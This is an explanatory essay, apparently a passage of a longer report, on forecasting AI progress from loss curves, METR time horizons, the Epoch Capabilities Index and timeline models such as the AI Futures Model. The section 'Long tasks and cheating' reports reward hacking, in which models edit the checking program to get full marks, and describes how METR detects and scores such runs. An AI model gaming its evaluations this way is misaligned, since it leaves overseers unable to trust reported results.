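In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined line segments to the loss series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The drop from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's took about a year and a half, but would have taken more than six years at the old rate.

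A scaling law relates loss to parameters and data, so it can hold perfectly even when a plot of loss over time bends sharply because a company changed its inputs or its recipe. To predict when a given loss will be reached, a forecaster has to predict those decisions as well.

OpenAI attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in a smaller part to automation, although it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Measurement may also have contributed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss per token. He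 also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Catching up would be a one-off gain, while automation of research could sustain the faster rate, so the forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. By 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's losses fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.054 in the next 21 months, if the company's best unreleased model is included, so the rate less than doubled. Some of the acceleration therefore seems to be shared between companies, but most of the sevenfold change looks specific to OpenAI.

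OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.732 would take two and a half to four months at the post-February rate, or one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate. OpenAI says it doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at the losses it has already reached.

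### From loss to ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted continued failure.

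*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models resulted from the choice of score. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if every digit is right. When GPT-3 models were scored by how many digits they got wrong, performance improved smoothly as the models got larger. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required the whole answer to match exactly.

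Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 20 steps and earns credit only if every step is correct. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step, and that errors are independent.

| Compute relative to the smallest model | Error per step | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 16% | 3% |
| 100 | 8% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 44% |
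| 10,000 | 2% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 82% |

The error per step follows a perfectly regular trend, but a test with 100 such problems would almost always give the smallest model a score of zero. The forecaster can recover the trend by measuring single steps or by sampling enough answers to observe rare successes. OpenAI similarly fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit predicted GPT-4's performance well on most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

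Schaeffer and colleagues explain why many jumps look abrupt, but those jumps can still matter, because a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from an answer with one wrong digit. Some jumps also remain under a different score. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth measures such as the Brier score.

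Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Whether a model picks the right option depends partly on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose incorrectly if its confidence in one wrong answer has grown faster.

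Direct tests of prediction have given mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell, following a roughly linear trend after a standard transformation, on only 39% of them. On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, changed abruptly or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could completely change the trend.

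Some forecasts have succeeded. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) predicted its largest model's score on a science exam by estimating the loss on the correct answers and converting it to accuracy. The forecast covered about four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. Krajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, extrapolated better by skipping the loss and fitting accuracy directly to compute, for models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Both results are for popular tests and a stable recipe, where one would expect prediction to work. They give less reason for confidence about a new task or a company that has changed its data.

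### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formulas so far describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining loss cannot reflect the effects of this stage because it is measured beforehand.

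*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a shared limit on development. The comparison below, from 机器之心's account of his post, sets OpenAI's losses against Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

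| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than o1 but a lower score, so ranking these models by loss would have put them in the wrong order. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had a similar loss, about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's score suggests that pretraining still matters, although that model also had more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o.

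Part of the gain comes from the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can work through a problem it could not solve in a single step. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a difficult school mathematics exam and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. Both o1 results used the same weights, and therefore the same N and D, so the improvement from 74% to 83% came entirely from using more compute per question.

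Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at run time and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months as a general acceleration in test scores. This makes it hard to say how much each change contributed. One measure, based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, didn't accelerate. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

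The timing of faster progress at individual companies also points to reinforcement learning as the cause. In a forum comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if they had adopted the same technique at different times.

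Reinforcement learning also has scaling curves, but they are S-shaped. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how success rates rise with training. By fitting an S-curve to the early part of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, they correctly predicted its later progress. Different training recipes levelled off at different success rates, so a curve fitted to one recipe cannot predict how well another will do.

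## Measuring AI abilities and extending the curve

A model's loss doesn't show which tasks the model can do, so forecasters also measure abilities directly and extrapolate the results. But most models fail nearly every problem on a new benchmark, and a few years later the best ones solve nearly all of them. Better models can then hardly raise the score, which is known as benchmark saturation. Researchers write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so forecasters have no long trend to extend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who might have extrapolated speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Forecasters can't predict scores on the tests of 2035 either, because nobody has written those tests yet.

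Two measures address this by putting easy and hard tests on a single scale. METR's time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each benchmark's difficulty from many models' scores.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task is two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality tests, according to its *Task-Completion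 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The tasks come from three collections. The shortest tasks take 1 to 30 seconds and represent single steps in a software developer's work. The longest include machine learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A third collection, HCAST, supplies most of the tasks in between and some of the long ones.

METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. Programs mark most of the results automatically. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

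p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^k. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. These values imply that k is about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

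Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in success rates produces a large change in the horizon. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line to the models that were the best available when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time.

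A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; the AI system usually finishes them several times faster. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so a system with this horizon cannot necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, which the 50% figure does not show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

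METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Time horizons measured on well-specified software tasks can therefore support claims about progress on those tasks, but they can't show how much of the economy AI could automate.

### The choice of starting date

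In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The update gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go. The table shows two-year projections using each doubling time, starting from Opus 4.5's new horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Projected 50% horizon | In 40-hour weeks |
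|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours | Under 2 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 250 hours | About 6 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,570 hours | About 39 |

The shortest and longest projections differ more than twentyfold, although they use the same starting value and kind of curve. Statistical error widens the range further. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which by itself allows growth of 23 to 113 times in two years.

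A long record averages out noise but gives weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers built with very different methods, while a short record follows recent methods more closely but contains few models. A forecaster also has to decide whether the faster recent growth will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates this growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable part of compute spending. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning many times over without a much larger total budget, but only while that spending is a small part of the total.

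The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones, a difference that nearly triples a two-year projection even though most of the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. In March 2026, it also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values are not its latest.

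### Long tasks and cheating

A logistic curve can locate the 50% point reliably only if the model fails on a fair number of tasks, and the best models now fail on few of METR's tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which tightened the estimates. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

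METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks, and the other 26 have estimated times. Measuring more is expensive, because each attempt takes a skilled person at least a day and only successful attempts count. If the estimates were all double the true times, a horizon in that range would also be roughly double its true value, and running the model more times would not reveal the error.

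METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even the lowest projection in the table, 70 hours, is far above that limit, so the current tasks can't show which of the three doubling times is right. METR says it is working on tasks for stronger models.

Cheating also makes measurement harder. A model can sometimes get full marks without doing the task, for example by editing the program that checks its work. This is called reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the score. The January update also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on.

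There is no neutral way to score a run in which the model cheated. If METR counts it as a success, the horizon includes work the model didn't do. If METR counts it as a failure, the horizon may be too low, because the model might have solved the problem without cheating. Dropping the run avoids both mistakes but leaves less data, and the dropped runs probably come more often from the hardest tasks, where a model has the most to gain by cheating. The choice can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks at some length without cheating, and counting its cheating as success raises this to 65%. If the odds of success rise by the same factor at every length and the curve is as shallow as Opus 4.5's, the horizon almost triples.

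### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't need human times. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a together from a large table of scores for many models and benchmarks. The table can have many gaps, as long as enough models have scores on more than one benchmark.

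Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and model B scores 60% on the new one. Nobody has to run B on the old test, where it would score close to 100%. A's two scores show how much harder the new test is, and the new test shows how far B is ahead of A. The index can therefore track progress across many generations of tests, even though each one saturates. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

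The same formula shows how to extrapolate a score that can't go above 100%. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(C − D)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line, while the score follows an S-curve. The table extrapolates from a test on which the best score was 2% one year and 7.5% the next.

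| Year | Straight line in the score | Constant percentage growth | Straight line in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| 4 | 19% | 105% | 56% |
| 5 | 24% | Impossible | 84% |
| 6 | 30% | Impossible | 95% |

Constant percentage growth soon predicts scores above 100%. The straight line in the score also passes 100% eventually, and before that it badly underestimates scores in the middle years, when progress on a test tends to look sudden. The log-odds line avoids both problems, but it still assumes that ability keeps rising at the same rate.

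It also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. A forecaster can rescale the scores to the real floor and ceiling, but has to know where the ceiling is. Even then, scores near the top contain little information. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds, as much as going from 50% to 67%, but on a test with 100 questions it takes only one more right answer, which could easily be luck.

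The ECI is therefore most useful for comparing models and for checking whether progress has sped up. It doesn't measure what a model can do in a job, and, like its benchmarks, it is biased towards problems that a program can mark. People have tried to give it a more concrete meaning by converting it to METR's scale. Among the models that METR measured, a doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a rise of about five ECI points. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR can't confirm a value that high with its tasks, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

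### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's blog report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

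The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

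Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. An outsider who used only released models would have seen less acceleration.

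The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects noise under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

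An acceleration is a ratio of two growth rates, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13 points, the ratio falls to about 1.5. According to Infobae, METR raises this possibility and adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would fit the lower figure for all developers.

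METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate and AI provides 80% of the extra speed, the company would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR attributes more of the speed-up in late 2025 to other causes. It is confident that training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, did not start growing faster. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be true, since money also buys researchers and experiments, but together they leave AI's share very uncertain.

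In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Self-reports can also be wrong. In a randomised trial described in METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them faster. That trial used AI systems from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's models.

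Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

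The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The growth in AECI scores is public, although the benchmarks behind it are partly internal. The 80% share depends mainly on METR's judgement of material that readers can't see, and METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. The same is true of METR's finding that no shortage of compute, data or new algorithms seemed likely to block further progress within 12 months. METR changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it isn't confident in the finding.

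The size of the acceleration matters in practice because of Anthropic's safety policy. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It is difficult to decide whether a company has crossed such a threshold using a measure that can be 1.1 or 2.9 depending on the analysis.

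### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI systems' monthly success rates for January to July on internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

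Naam calculates from these figures an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own number is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores and METR's trend are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

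Part of the gap comes from the way people time the tasks. METR's human times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the company data use the specialist's time, this difference alone could make OpenAI's 16 minutes equivalent to nearly three hours on METR's scale.

The definition of success differs too. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. Company researchers often leave part of the instructions unstated, and they want results they can use. METR measured this difference in 2025 by running an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks from its trial with developers. It reported that the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

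Opus 4.5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a slightly stricter standard for success shortens its horizon a lot. After a tenfold correction for timing, a 3.3-fold gap remains at OpenAI. A standard strict enough to lower success from 80% to 67% on tasks of a given length would explain the whole gap. Naam's figures therefore don't show that the benchmark results are false, but they do show that a nine-hour horizon doesn't mean an employee can hand over a day's work and expect a usable result four times out of five.

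Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast by about 15 months, or five doublings at 89 days each. But if the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend overstates the rate of progress on real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

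Four months is a short record for such a conclusion. In that period, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.6 if it doubled every 89 days and by 1.5 if it doubled every 196 days. Small changes in success rates could produce a difference of that size, for the same reason that they move METR's horizons so much. The tasks may also have changed. METR gives every model the same set, whereas researchers choose what to give an AI system and are likely to try harder work as the systems improve. Success rates can then stay flat while the systems get better. People may also avoid giving AI tasks they expect it to fail, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

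The internal data are still more relevant than METR's tasks for forecasting how much AI will speed up research. But only the companies can collect them, and each company decides what counts as a task and as a success. Anthropic has published less detail of this kind than OpenAI, so outsiders can't yet compare Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration on benchmarks with the success of its AI systems in everyday work.

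## Turning a trend into an arrival date

To turn a trend in time horizons or benchmark scores into an arrival date, a forecaster has to name a milestone, decide which value on the measured scale corresponds to it, and assume a growth rate up to that value. Most recent forecasts also assume that AI will speed up AI research, so the growth rate will rise. Past data mainly inform the growth rate. The other choices depend largely on judgement, and they can move the date by years.

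### From a horizon to a date

If the time horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it reaches a threshold H* after

months = d × log₂(H*/H)

METR's measurements are reliable only up to about 16 hours, so the table starts from an assumed 50% horizon of 16 hours for the best model in March 2026. It uses doubling times of 4 months, close to the recent pace, and 7 months, close to the average since 2019.

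| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| One working century (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 54 months (September 2030) | 95 months (February 2034) |

No measurement shows which row gives the time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. A month might be enough if people can split large projects into month-long pieces and check each piece. It might be far too short if the hard part is keeping a large project coherent for years. A century is also a serious candidate, since Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he did not know whether a one-month horizon was enough or whether AI would need 100 years. If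 the horizon doubles every 4 months, AI would reach 100 years almost three and a half years after it reached one month.

Kokotajlo was referring to 80% horizons, which are much shorter than 50% ones. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon on METR's original tasks. If that ratio stayed the same, requiring 80% success would add 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower.

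The arrival date also depends on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year after 21 months and a working century after 31, compared with 28 and 54 if every doubling takes 4 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4/0.1 = 40 months. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less, but the date depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

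### Biological anchors

Before there were time horizons to extrapolate, some forecasters used the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed estimate in 2020, known as the biological anchors report. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

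Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She asked how much compute it would take to train a machine of similar ability, and gave weight to six answers, or anchors. The lowest was the computation one brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Of the four in between, she extrapolated three from the training of neural networks and based one on the size of the human genome. She then projected the price of compute, spending on the largest training run and improvements in algorithms to find when a developer could afford each amount. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

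For the three neural-network anchors, the most important uncertain parameter was the effective horizon length, which is how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This is different from METR's time horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but a plan for running a company may take months to succeed or fail. Training compute was proportional to the horizon length, and Cotra's short, medium and long versions were each about a thousand times longer than the one before. Under her assumptions about later growth, a thousandfold increase in required compute delayed the arrival date by seven or eight years.

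In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could help develop the rest. She also gave more weight to short training horizons and considered how early AI products could attract investment and speed up research.

Later models in this tradition included that feedback explicitly. According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with his own settings. Updating only the data on compute and algorithms gives medians about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

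### Feedback from automated research

*AI 2027* depended heavily on feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. According to a commenter on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, the forecast's core argument is that developers first build a "superhuman coder", which can fully automate research engineering. Without its help, people might then need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If the coder made research ten times as fast, for example, that work would take six months.

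Dividing the human time by a speed-up in this way leaves out diminishing returns. A simplified version of the equation that economists use for research shows the effect:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

S is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as S rises. If β is zero, doubling R permanently doubles the growth rate. If β is positive, doubling R speeds up growth at first, but the gain fades because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If better AI also increases research effort, so that R is proportional to S^α, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(α − β), and progress keeps accelerating only if α is larger than β. This is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without extra compute.

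The timelines model behind *AI 2027* implicitly set β to zero, which the AI Futures Project had not noticed. It corrected this in December 2025, along with a programming error that had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model's arrival date for the superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. Lower estimates of automation's effect accounted for about two of those years. About one year each came from updated parameter values, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and a new allowance for the compute that experiments need.

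### Inside the AI Futures Model

The revised model simulates the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency). Each run has its own parameter values, and the spread of results gives a probability for each date.

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the original version, the forecaster chose the METR horizon an AI would need to reach this level, and the model converted that horizon into a level of effective compute. Automated coding then makes experiments quicker to set up but doesn't add chips to run them on, so further increases in coding speed help less and less.

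The second stage depends on "research taste", skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can do all of the company's AI research and has taste equal to the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves AI without needing people.

The speed of the third stage depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. To measure this, the AI Futures Project assumes only taste improves and divides the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes by the time the previous one took. In the *AI 2027* model this ratio was about 0.7, so if the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months. In the new model's median case the ratio is 1.2, and ten doublings would take 13 years, though growth in compute would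 shorten that considerably. In 38% of the new model's simulations the ratio is below 1, which means each doubling would be faster than the last from better taste alone.

The project says that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out.

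### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely only on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, and that disagreements about the curve led to vastly different dates. It added two other ways to locate the threshold.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes only the starting uplift.

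| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff surveys probably give figures that are too high. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but some of the rise may come from a change in method, because the first figure was the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's 5 months is a more cautious rate than the surveys imply.

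The revenue method relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue grew about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecaster guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, customers and how much compute a company sets aside to serve them.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him slightly more confident. But the methods weren't independent, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The same person chose the thresholds for all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his parameters.

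### How the medians moved

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early to mid-2032 (Automated Coder) | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) | January 2029 (Automated Coder) |
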